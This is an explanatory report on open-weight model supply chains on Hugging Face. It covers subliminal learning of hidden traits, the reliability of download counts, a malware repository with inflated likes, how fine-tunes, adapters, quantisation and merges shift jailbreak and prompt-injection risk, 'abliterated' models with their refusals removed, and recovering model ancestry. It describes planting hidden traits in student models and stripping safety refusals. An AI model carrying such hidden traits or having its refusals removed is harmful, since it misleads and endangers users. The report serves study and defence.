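Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the effect varied widely. They trained each student on 10,000 number lists. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student whose teacher favoured Trump did so in about 78%. The effect was smaller with Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent with Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite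 animal. A simple classifier trained to tell one teacher's number lists from the control lists did barely better than chance, so someone who opened the dataset would probably see nothing wrong.

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is fragile. They found it when they trained adapters but not when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training but only 12.9% with no prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

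Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about adapters. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin matrices, so a lower rank leaves less room for change. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) depends on the rank, so they tuned it separately for each. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalising large weight changes and adding more unique data both strengthened the effect in high-rank adapters. With far more data, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait.

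This suggests that subliminal learning isn't limited to adapters, and it would matter even if it were, because adapters are common on the Hub. But Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. Most of these experiments also tested harmless preferences that researchers planted on purpose, so they don't show how often a fine-tune on the Hub has picked up a dangerous trait by accident.

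Knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to tell which trait the student acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a different colour more than for the teacher's own. Egan and colleagues therefore look for an unknown trait in the student's weights. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change that is nearly the same in every copy. Their estimate is *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In the simplest case, this divides each average change by its variance. A skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average of 2 and a variance of 0.1 scores 20.

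The method recovered animal preferences without advance knowledge of them. However, it always returns some direction, so a person still has to amplify that direction in the model and observe the effect. It also requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, and the Hub's `datasets` field can't be used to identify them.

### What a dataset entry would need

Nierbeck and Goodyear describe a more detailed record in Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for documenting training data. The record links to a separate one for each dataset and gives the number of tokens (pieces of text) and each dataset's share of the total. The developer also marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. The "undisclosed" option would distinguish a developer who chose not to name the data from one who forgot. Sourcelume doesn't check whether the claims are true, but it publishes them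 in a form that others can check.

For a safety judgement, the entry would also need to show how the developer selected the data and which models wrote or judged it. Deskhand might write the following for Heron-Support, using invented fields that the Hub doesn't have:

```
training_data:
- name: deskhand/support-chats
  revision: 4b19c0e
  used: 38,800 of 52,000 conversations
  selection: removed chats shorter than three turns
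  written_by: staff (half), osprey/Osprey-Chat (half)
- name: deskhand/refusals
  revision: 90ad2f7
  used: all 1,200 examples
  written_by: northfield/Heron-Chat
order: mixed together
disclosure: complete for this step only
```

A reader could see that 3% of the data taught refusals and that the parent model had written those examples. The reader could also look up Osprey-Chat's parent. Hidden traits would be a greater concern if Osprey-Chat and Heron-Support came from the same base model, but they would still be a concern otherwise, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Deskhand would also need to publish any system prompt it had given Osprey-Chat, because the prompt was the source of the trait in most of these experiments.

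Even this entry would mainly help a reader decide what to test. Hardly anyone reading a perfect description of Alpaca's 100 list requests would guess that training on them could undo a model's safety training. Measured effects would be more useful. Deskhand could report how often the model complied with the same harmful requests before and after training, and the maker of a public dataset could put similar results on the dataset's card. The maker would need to name the model tested, since after training on SAMSum, one Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time and a larger one 53.3%.

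## What download counts and likes reveal

Uploaders write the licence and the dataset list, but the Hub counts downloads and likes itself. Uploaders can't edit these counts directly, so popularity looks like the most objective information on a model's page. Many people also treat it as a recommendation, assuming that somebody would already have noticed if a model with two million downloads were dangerous.

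### How the Hub counts a download

A download counted by Hugging Face may not transfer any of the model's weights. Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", because a repository can contain dozens of files and counting every one would make large models look more popular than small ones. The usual query file is config.json, a short settings file that most software reads before it loads a model. Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as its size. Software can use a HEAD request to check that a saved copy is up to date.

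Suppose a company runs Heron-Support on a server that restarts every hour and requests config.json each time. That server alone would add about 720 downloads a month.

For GGUF files, however, the Hub counts every file, because each one contains a complete model. If smallbits offers Heron-Duet at eight levels of precision, anyone who copies the whole repository adds eight downloads. The rule for datasets is stricter. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download.

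The count can also be too low. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model without a recognised query file can stay at zero even while people download its weights.

The public download count covers only the last 30 days, so it can fall. A reply in *Model download statistics* explains this to a researcher who was puzzled by a drop. Programs can request an all-time total instead, but that has fallen too. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user recorded the all-time totals of three popular models over five days in June 2026. The totals dropped by between 3.6% and 10.4%, and Qwen3.5-4B's fell by 1.7 million. A Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the team was working on.

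Download counts miss much of a model's use. Someone can download Heron-Duet-GGUF once and run it every day for a year, and a hosting service can serve thousands of customers from one copy. People also copy models to other sites, where Hugging Face can't count downloads or remove anything. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of the whole Hub in November 2026, which found five models carrying malicious software, with 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. When a repository disappears from the Hub, its public download count disappears too, but the copies on people's computers still work.

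### What the full logs add

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which outsiders don't have. These records count each user at most once per model per day, so a server that restarts and downloads a model every hour would add 30 downloads a month instead of 720.

Even after this correction, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues blame old automated software that keeps loading models nobody is really using. For example, every run of an automated test for vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model. The researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This makes new models easier to compare, but it also discards real use of older ones. It would exclude, for example, a hospital's daily use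 of a three-year-old model.

Download rankings depend on whether older models are counted. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, came first with 2.8% of downloads. Without that age limit, older models for classifying text and images accounted for a far larger share.

The logs also show that downloads are uneven. Models with at least 200 downloads each made up less than half of the Hub but received 97.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues also listed the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks, and the 2,875 models that appeared on at least one of those lists received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same percentage for only 200 models, which looks like a misreading.

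Most users can't look up a model's download history. Hugging Face offers charts and daily records through Publisher Analytics, a paid feature that covers only an organisation's own repositories. Anyone else has to save the public figure every day to find out whether Heron-Chat's downloads grew steadily or arrived in one afternoon.

### Popularity and documentation

Chae and colleagues conclude that download counts have no value for predicting how complete a model's documentation is. For their 500 most-downloaded models, they compared each model's downloads with the number of safety-related keywords on its card. They tried several kinds of curve, and R² was below 0.01 for all of them, meaning that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts.

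That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. All 500 models were already extremely popular, so the comparison couldn't show whether they had better cards than obscure models. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, and noise could easily hide a weak relationship.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of models and did find a difference. The researchers collected 66,909 models in February 2026 and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes. By either measure, the popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers and software. The two studies don't really conflict, because a card can include detailed instructions for running a model but no information about how it responds to harmful requests.

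Wu and colleagues also trained a program to predict popularity from 31 features of a repository, including its size, the length of its card and the number of files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program would rank them correctly by downloads about 86% of the time. None of the 31 features measured how a model behaves or whether anyone had tested its safety. Safety might still influence which models people choose, but the program could predict their choices quite well without any data on it.

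Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between models' likes and their downloads over 30 days. A value of 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no tendency to agree. The two differ partly because likes accumulate over a model's whole life. Automated downloads probably explain some of the remaining difference, since a person has to choose to give a like.

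Most models have too few likes to interpret. The researchers had 967,002 models before they excluded those with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of them. A model like Heron-Duet-GGUF would probably have one like or none, which wouldn't be evidence for or against it.

Popularity can bring scrutiny, but mainly of faults that bother users. If Heron-Chat regularly crashed or gave nonsensical answers, some of its many users would complain. People are much less likely to report that a model answers harmful requests, especially if they chose it for that reason. A model modified to stop refusing such requests may even get likes because of that change.

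### A malicious model at the top of the trending list

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, somebody uploaded an imitation under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a file called start.bat or loader.py (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

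On a Windows computer, that file secretly fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The file also printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Such names don't prove that an account is fake, but it is hard to explain why 657 of the 667 would fit these two patterns if the accounts were real. Some of the same accounts also followed another user who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code.

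The number of victims may be well below 244,000, because a script could have made most of the requests and the attack failed on Mac and Linux computers. But the fake popularity probably attracted real people, because it put the repository at the top of a list that visitors use to find new models.

This kind of attention can be cheap to buy. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) examines popularity figures for open-source software, where downloads are easy to automate and people sell stars, the equivalent of likes. The researchers cite prices of €0.08 for a basic star on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and €0.80 for one from an account that is harder to detect. At those prices, 667 stars would cost between about €53 and €534. Likes on Hugging Face may be priced differently, but an attacker who expects to empty cryptocurrency wallets could afford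 much more.

Swierzy and colleagues recommend checking how a project's numbers have changed over time, since a long history is the hardest thing to fake. They also suggest looking for inconsistencies. Visitors to Open-OSS/privacy-filter couldn't see its download history, but they could have noticed that a repository less than a day old had a quarter of a million downloads. They could also have noticed the account name, since OpenAI had published the real model as openai/privacy-filter. The model card was little help because nearly everything on it came from a genuine OpenAI release.

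### Popularity as a measure of exposure

Download counts are more useful for estimating how many people a flaw could affect. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that models with more downloads and likes tended to appear in more applications. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses downloads as its main measure of adoption and adds figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many hosted models. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided its selection of models and users was too narrow.

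A rough estimate of the harm from a model's failures to refuse is

harmful answers = downloads × harmful requests per download × share of those requests answered

Suppose Heron-Chat complies with 3% of harmful requests and Heron-Duet-GGUF with 60%. Suppose also that there is one harmful request for every ten downloads of either model:

| | Heron-Chat | Heron-Duet-GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per month | 2,000,000 | 500 |
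| Harmful requests per month | 200,000 | 50 |
| Share answered | 3% | 60% |
| Harmful answers per month | 6,000 | 30 |

Heron-Duet-GGUF is far worse at refusing harmful requests, but Heron-Chat gives 200 times as many harmful answers. If testing helped Northfield halve Heron-Chat's failure rate, that would prevent 3,000 harmful answers a month, whereas deleting Heron-Duet-GGUF would prevent 30. A tester with time for only one model should therefore test Heron-Chat.

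The counts don't need to be accurate for this purpose. Even if automated software made nine-tenths of Heron-Chat's downloads, the model would still give 600 harmful answers a month. Models differ so much in popularity that large errors in the counts often don't change their ranking, although a tester should leave out any count that looks deliberately inflated.

The assumption that both models get harmful requests at the same rate is weaker. If smallbits had advertised its model as "uncensored", it might have attracted people who want the answers Heron-Chat refuses to give. The two models would do equal harm if users of the smaller one made 20 harmful requests per download instead of 0.1, which is entirely possible for a model with its refusals removed.

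The calculation also treats all harmful answers as equally bad. For a risk such as help with making a biological weapon, one useful answer could do more harm than thousands of rude replies, and a determined person would look for the most compliant model, even if few people had downloaded it. When testing for that kind of risk, testers should choose models by what they can do and how easily they comply, and give download counts little weight.

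Exposure also depends on the type of model. Many of the most-downloaded models on the Hub classify text or turn it into lists of numbers for search engines. These models don't need refusal testing because they can't give anyone instructions for making a weapon, but their files still need to be scanned for hidden code, which any downloaded file could contain.

### Where testing pays

Chen and colleagues found that models early in a chain of derivation averaged 469,382 downloads, while those late in a chain averaged 1,029. Testing one average early model therefore covers as many downloads as testing about 456 late ones. A few very popular models probably raise the early average, but the researchers also found that parent models received 82% of all downloads, while derived models with no children of their own received about 6%.

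An early model's download count can still understate how far its flaws could spread. People who use an adapter usually download its parent as well, which adds to the parent's count, but downloading a quantised copy such as Heron-Duet-GGUF adds nothing to Heron-Chat's count. A popular family could have many of these uncounted downloads. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, cites reports of more than 151,000 repositories derived from Alibaba's Qwen models.

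In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues corrected for this by following the declared links upwards and crediting each download to the original model. When a merge had several parents, they followed only the first one listed. A download of Heron-Duet-GGUF would count towards Heron-Chat if mixbench had listed Heron-Support first, but towards Plover-Stories if the order were reversed. If a model's uploader had named no parent, they credited the download to that model. Totals for a family therefore depend on how well uploaders fill in `base_model`.

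Testing early also lets a developer fix a flaw before other people build on the model. But the test covers only the early model's own downloads unless its results hold for the models derived from it.

Some derived models are popular enough to be worth testing themselves. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, an account that shares converted copies of other developers' models, received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for those from DeepSeek's own account. A tester who checked only original models would miss files that more people run, so it makes more sense to sort candidates by downloads than by how far removed they are from the original.

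## Whether a derived model's risks follow from its ancestors

Northfield's tests of Heron-Chat would be far more useful if the results also held for Heron-Support and everything built on it. To measure how well results carry over, Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on both models in 105 pairs, each made up of a popular model and one derived from it. The derived model was a fine-tune in 75 pairs and a quantised copy or merge in the other 30.

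The researchers tested three risks. For hallucination, they counted how many of 10,000 responses to news passages were unfaithful to the text. For jailbreaks, they counted how many of 520 harmful test cases succeeded. For prompt injection, they counted how often, in 4,900 cases, the model obeyed an instruction hidden in material it was working on, such as an email it had to summarise. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

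### Full fine-tuning and adapter training

The results depended heavily on whether the developer had trained all of the parent's weights or only a small set of them, as with an adapter. The table gives the child's score minus its parent's:

| Training method | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (19 pairs) | −0.21 to +0.07, median −0.06 | −0.15 to +0.36, median −0.03 | +0.16 to +0.36, median +0.22 |
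| Adapter-style (16 pairs) | −0.01 to 0.00, median 0.00 | −0.09 to +0.01, median −0.04 | −0.08 to +0.03, median 0.00 |
| Other or unclear (40 pairs) | median 0.00 | median −0.02 | median +0.11 |

Suppose Heron-Chat has a jailbreak score of 0.10. If Deskhand trained all of Heron-Chat's weights to make Heron-Support, these results would put Heron-Support's score anywhere from 0 (refusing every harmful request) to 0.46 (complying with nearly half of them). If Deskhand used adapter-style training, the range would be only 0.01 to 0.11.

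Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning amplifies risks, but their results differ by risk. Vulnerability to prompt injection increased throughout the reported range. On jailbreaks, at least half of the fully fine-tuned models did slightly better than their parents, and the added risk comes from the minority that did much worse. Hallucination usually fell. A child can therefore hallucinate less than its parent but be more vulnerable to prompt injection, so a reader can't use one risk to predict another.

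The ranges come from small samples. If 20 pairs are drawn at random from the same population, each is equally likely to have the largest or the smallest change, so the twentieth has a 2 in 20 (10%) chance of falling outside the range of the first 19. The true chance is probably higher, because the published ranges seem to leave out unusual results. Chen and colleagues mention adapter-style models whose prompt-injection scores rose or fell significantly, yet the range for that group is narrow. They also chose the pairs with the most downloads, and a hobbyist's fine-tune may behave differently.

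They followed six longer chains as well and found that the same patterns held in most cases.

### What the `finetune` label leaves out

To use these ranges, a reader must know how Deskhand trained Heron-Support. The Hub's `finetune` label doesn't show this because it covers several kinds of training, including distillation, which can also pass on hidden traits.

A model trained with an adapter can also be labelled a fine-tune. Deskhand could train an adapter, merge it into the parent's weights (*W* + *BA*) and upload the result as an ordinary model. The repository would contain no adapter files, so the Hub would probably list Heron-Support as a fine-tune. A careful reader would then have to allow for a score of up to 0.46, even though adapter training suggests a limit of about 0.11.

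Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They studied 75 of the most popular fine-tunes on the Hub and put 40 of them in a catch-all group for less common methods and models with incomplete metadata, rather than in either of the two main groups.

The `adapter` label is more informative, partly because an adapter's configuration file names the exact method. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected 49,982 of these files from the Hub and found that 96% of the adapters used LoRA.

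### Whether adapters preserve safety

Other researchers have found that adapters can make a model much less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used two datasets of harmless instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which control the random choices made during training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including a control experiment, this produced 150 models.

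The researchers sent the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 44 kinds of risk. In every combination, the trained models complied much more often than the parent.

The results also varied between runs. After four passes through Dolly, a Llama model might comply with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Even the same model scored differently when the researchers retested it, because its answers were partly random. A difference of a few points between a parent and a child, each tested once, could therefore be chance. Most of the jailbreak changes that Chen and colleagues report for adapter-style training are that small.

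The choice of starting models may explain part of the disagreement about adapters. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base releases from Meta and Mistral, which lack that training. If they used those releases, the low initial scores may have had little to do with safety. A base model often rambles instead of answering, and training on Dolly would teach it to answer all kinds of questions, including harmful ones.

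The control experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it became far less harmful than after training on the original answers. Fraser and colleagues conclude instead that unfamiliar content makes the model more harmful, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Taraghi and colleagues started with four chat models trained to follow instructions (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They trained versions of each on harmless conversations and analysed 235 of those versions. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Safety generally held steady or improved with LoRA and with IA³, a method that rescales signals inside the model. It fell more often with two methods that learn a string of artificial tokens to place before the user's text, but those two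 account for only about 2% of the adapters the researchers found on the Hub.

The choice of parent affected safety much more than further training did. Before any further training, Llama gave safe answers to 93.9% of the harmful requests and Mistral to 55.2%. This 39-point gap is about 15 times the average change from training. Someone choosing between two adapters would therefore learn something useful from `base_model` even if neither had been tested. A reader could also have guessed Mistral's lower score from its model card, which warned that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism".

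An average can still hide a problem in specific categories. Child abuse and adult content were among the four models' safest categories before training, but safety fell the most in those two.

### Children of the same parent

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested fine-tunes that other people had already published. They compared them with two small parents, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks measured safety, and the average of the five gives each model a safety score out of 100. Here are some of the changes from parent to child:

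| Model | Parent | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 |

Models with the same parent differed by as much as 20 points in the Llama family and 32 in the Qwen family. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for Llama's children and almost no change for Qwen's. However, they deliberately included one Llama model that isn't a child, the base model from which Meta made the chat model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

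The model cards did not predict these scores well. Some models with safety notes scored close to their parent, while others scored very differently. The model advertised as "abliterated" lost only 1.9 points. Each benchmark counts for a fifth of the score, so failing one completely could have lowered the score by up to 20 points. Either the attempt to remove refusals mostly failed, or the parent had few effective refusals to lose.

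A higher safety score isn't always an improvement. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's safety score rose by 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7, so it may have become less willing or less able to answer requests of any kind.

Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some that were unsafe by design, so their averages don't describe a typical fine-tune. The differences between sibling models are better evidence, and they show that two models can correctly list the same `base_model` yet differ greatly in safety.

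### Why ordinary training can undo refusals

Refusals may be easy to lose because many are stock phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, sent harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". In another experiment, a model learned to give a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. This suggests it was memorising a phrase, with little connection to what made each request harmful.

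The researchers then gave several models safety training followed by ordinary training. In one case, the ordinary training raised Mistral-7B-v0.1's share of harmful answers from 18% to 73%. When they wrote safety answers that explained what was wrong with each request, the share rose from 11% to 70%. The explanations helped a little, but most of the damage still occurred, so stock phrases can't be the only cause.

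A small share of the examples in a dataset may cause most of the harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to search for these examples that can process a dataset of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. A company in Deskhand's position could screen its conversations this way before training on them.

Screening probably won't be enough by itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with newly safety-trained models that resisted every attack in its test. In one case, training on 100 random harmless examples raised the attackers' success rate from 0% to 83%. The rate still rose to 54% with the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training. Large developers may train refusals more thoroughly than these researchers did, but a reader of Northfield's card can't tell how well Heron-Chat's refusals would hold up.

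### Quantised copies and merges

Quantisation is less likely to change a model's behaviour, provided the precision doesn't fall too far. Chen and colleagues tested four models at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight, and the 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly had risks similar to their parents'.

According to the paper's introduction, 2-bit copies tend to be easier to jailbreak, but the detailed results show a sudden drop in successful jailbreaks and prompt injections, especially for the two smallest models. Hallucination generally rose. The detailed results are the better guide to what the researchers measured, although Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 2-bit copies were more vulnerable.

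Even if jailbreaks succeed less often on a model quantized to 2 bits, the model may not be safer in a useful sense. A very small model could lose so much ability that it can no longer follow instructions, harmful or not.

Merges were the hardest to predict. Chen and colleagues tested eight and found that their scores were usually close to the best or worst parent's score and rarely near the parents' average. Suppose Heron-Support has a jailbreak score of 0.10 and Plover-Stories has 0.60. Their merge, Heron-Duet, would probably score close to 0.10 or 0.60 rather than the average of 0.35, and its card wouldn't show which.

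Eight merges are too few to establish such a rule. If merged models' scores fell at random between their two parents' scores, half would still be closer to one parent's score than to the average. The practical lesson is better supported than the rule, because testing Heron-Chat or even Heron-Support clearly can't replace testing Heron-Duet.

### Flaws in a model's files

Ancestry also helps track security flaws in model files, but different flaws pass to derived models in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues traced warnings from parent models to their fine-tuned children. These warnings cover code that runs when a user loads the model, hidden changes to the model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

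If Heron-Chat's file contained malicious code, the code could run on Deskhand's computer when Deskhand loaded the model. Deskhand's training software would normally save the new weights to a new file without copying the code. The child model is more likely to inherit the risky file format than the code, as most children of the flagged sentiment classifier did. A backdoor in the architecture can pass to the child more directly, because fine-tuning usually leaves the architecture unchanged.

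A warning on a parent model doesn't prove that models derived from it are dangerous, or that anyone meant harm. For example, the flagged model that appears most often in other people's software is a tiny test model from Hugging Face.

These flaws also spread in ways that `base_model` can't record. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models mentioned in code from 5,040 GitHub projects, and flagged models also appeared in 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face. The flagged models' fine-tuned children had 22,963 downloads in total, while the sentiment classifier alone had more than 655,000, so far more people are probably exposed by using a flagged model directly than by using one of its children.

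### Models advertised as "uncensored"

People can remove most refusals from an open-weight model, and many who do so advertise it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that the Hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. All three tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards.

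The total depends on what a researcher counts:

- *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) used dozens of search terms, looked through the accounts of known producers and had GPT-5 classify the results. It counted 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026, including copies, merges and 178 datasets.
- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models a year earlier. Its total includes models such as GPT-J, which never had refusals to remove.

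Tags and names don't identify these models perfectly. 10a Labs started with 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false positives, although some of those were probably unrelated models from the accounts it had searched. Uploaders can also choose to add an adult-content warning, but only 16.5% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had one, so the warning can't replace the tags.

Uploaders who tag a model as having no refusals are often right. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions. The uploader of one altered version claims, based on their own tests, that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. But such alterations can also have little effect, as with the "abliterated" Llama model that lost only 1.9 points. Still, an uploader who advertises missing refusals gives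 a much clearer warning than one who writes only `finetune`.

The label doesn't show how people will use the model. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models and judged 25% of them explicitly malicious. The others could have had legitimate uses.

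Ancestry matters because most repositories of models with their refusals removed are copies. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Quantisation at 4 or 8 bits mostly preserves a model's behaviour, so a copy of a model that no longer refuses will probably not refuse either. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and most people who made copies hadn't removed any refusals themselves.

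Deleting the original does not delete these copies. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but another altered version of GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available in November. Some copies are also on other sites, such as Ollama.

The `base_model` field can preserve a warning that the uploader of a copy leaves out. Suppose somebody publishes Heron-Chat-abliterated, and smallbits uploads a quantised copy named Heron-Mini, with no tag and no mention of refusals. If smallbits names the parent correctly, `base_model` will contain the word "abliterated", and a reader could recognise the danger even after the original is gone.

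## Whether missing or false history can be recovered

If smallbits leaves `base_model` blank on Heron-Mini, or names a harmless model instead, the word "abliterated" disappears from the page. But the model's files may still contain evidence of where it came from.

Sometimes that evidence covers only part of the history. In metadata from March 2025 hosted on Hugging Face, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has no declared parent, although it had about 1.5 million downloads. Its name suggests that its weights came from a Qwen model and its training text from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing weights could confirm the Qwen parent but not the DeepSeek teacher.

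### Predicting fields from configuration files

The easiest evidence to check is the settings file, config.json. Changing a model often changes which settings the file contains. For example, a quantised copy may gain `quantization_config.bits`, and some merges have `merged_models`. Ajibode and colleagues built a program, SemFin, that checks which of 408 settings and tags are present, not their values. It learns from models with declared metadata which combinations go with which licence, task or method of derivation.

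SemFin predicted the method correctly for 83.2% of 16,579 models held back from training, compared with 74% for licences. A simpler approach, a majority vote among models with the same parent, was right about the method 68% of the time when it could make a prediction.

With the predictions added, the number of chains with known methods rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Ajibode and colleagues describe this as an expansion of 75.9%, but the number more than quadrupled. The 75.9% is the share of the final total that had been hidden:

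(131,788 − 31,795) ÷ 131,788 = 0.759

The growth was 99,993 ÷ 31,795, or about 314%.

SemFin supplied only the type of link for models in these chains that already had a named parent, so it recovered no missing parents. For Plover-Stories, it might predict "fine-tune" but couldn't identify the parent.

Anyone who publishes a predicted field should label it as an estimate, not a record. About one predicted method in six is wrong. If the errors are independent, two predicted steps in a row are both right only about 69% of the time.

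The accuracy figure is a little too high. The researchers took most of the answers they treated as correct from keyword searches of uploaders' own wording, so if uploaders often call distilled models fine-tunes, SemFin learns to do the same. The test models also had all five predicted fields filled in, and models with blank fields may be harder to predict.

SemFin's main weakness for safety is that it never examines the weights. Someone can remove a model's refusals without changing config.json. If the uploader also omits tags that would reveal the change, SemFin cannot detect it.

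### Rebuilding family trees from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to reconstruct whole model families from the weights. They measured the distance between two models by subtracting one set of weights from the other, layer by layer, and averaging the size of the differences. In a family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links between two models. For adapter training, they used the rank of the difference instead, because an adapter changes each weight matrix in only a limited number of directions.

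Distance can't show which model came first. For that, the researchers used kurtosis, which measures how many weights lie far from the average:

kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (*w* − μ)²]²

Here *w* is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer. Kurtosis tended to rise during training on broad data and fall during specialised fine-tuning, so a parent model should have higher kurtosis than a model fine-tuned from it.

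Suppose somebody fine-tunes Heron-Support into Heron-Clinic, and the cards of Heron-Chat and both descendants are blank. Heron-Support is at a distance of 4 from Heron-Chat and 3 from Heron-Clinic, and the distance between Heron-Chat and Heron-Clinic is 5. The shortest way to connect all three uses the links of length 4 and 3, for a total of 7, which puts Heron-Support in the middle. If Heron-Chat has the highest kurtosis, it goes at the top. For larger collections, an algorithm searches for the tree with the lowest total distance, plus a penalty for each link that points the wrong way according to kurtosis.

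The researchers counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right:

| Test collection | Correct links |
|---|---|
| 105 models, adapters of varying rank | 100% |
| 105 models, adapters of one rank | 96% |
| 105 models, full fine-tuning | 94% |
| 105 models, both kinds of training | 83% |
| 121 models in one five-level family | 79% |

At 79%, only about 39% of the four-link chains in the deepest family would be entirely right if errors were independent.

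Quantising half the models reduced the method's accuracy by less than 1%, and deleting 90% of the weights reduced it by 4%. Merged models are a bigger problem because the method assigns each model a single parent, so it would miss at least one of Heron-Duet's two parents. Horwitz and colleagues report only a preliminary experiment on finding both parents.

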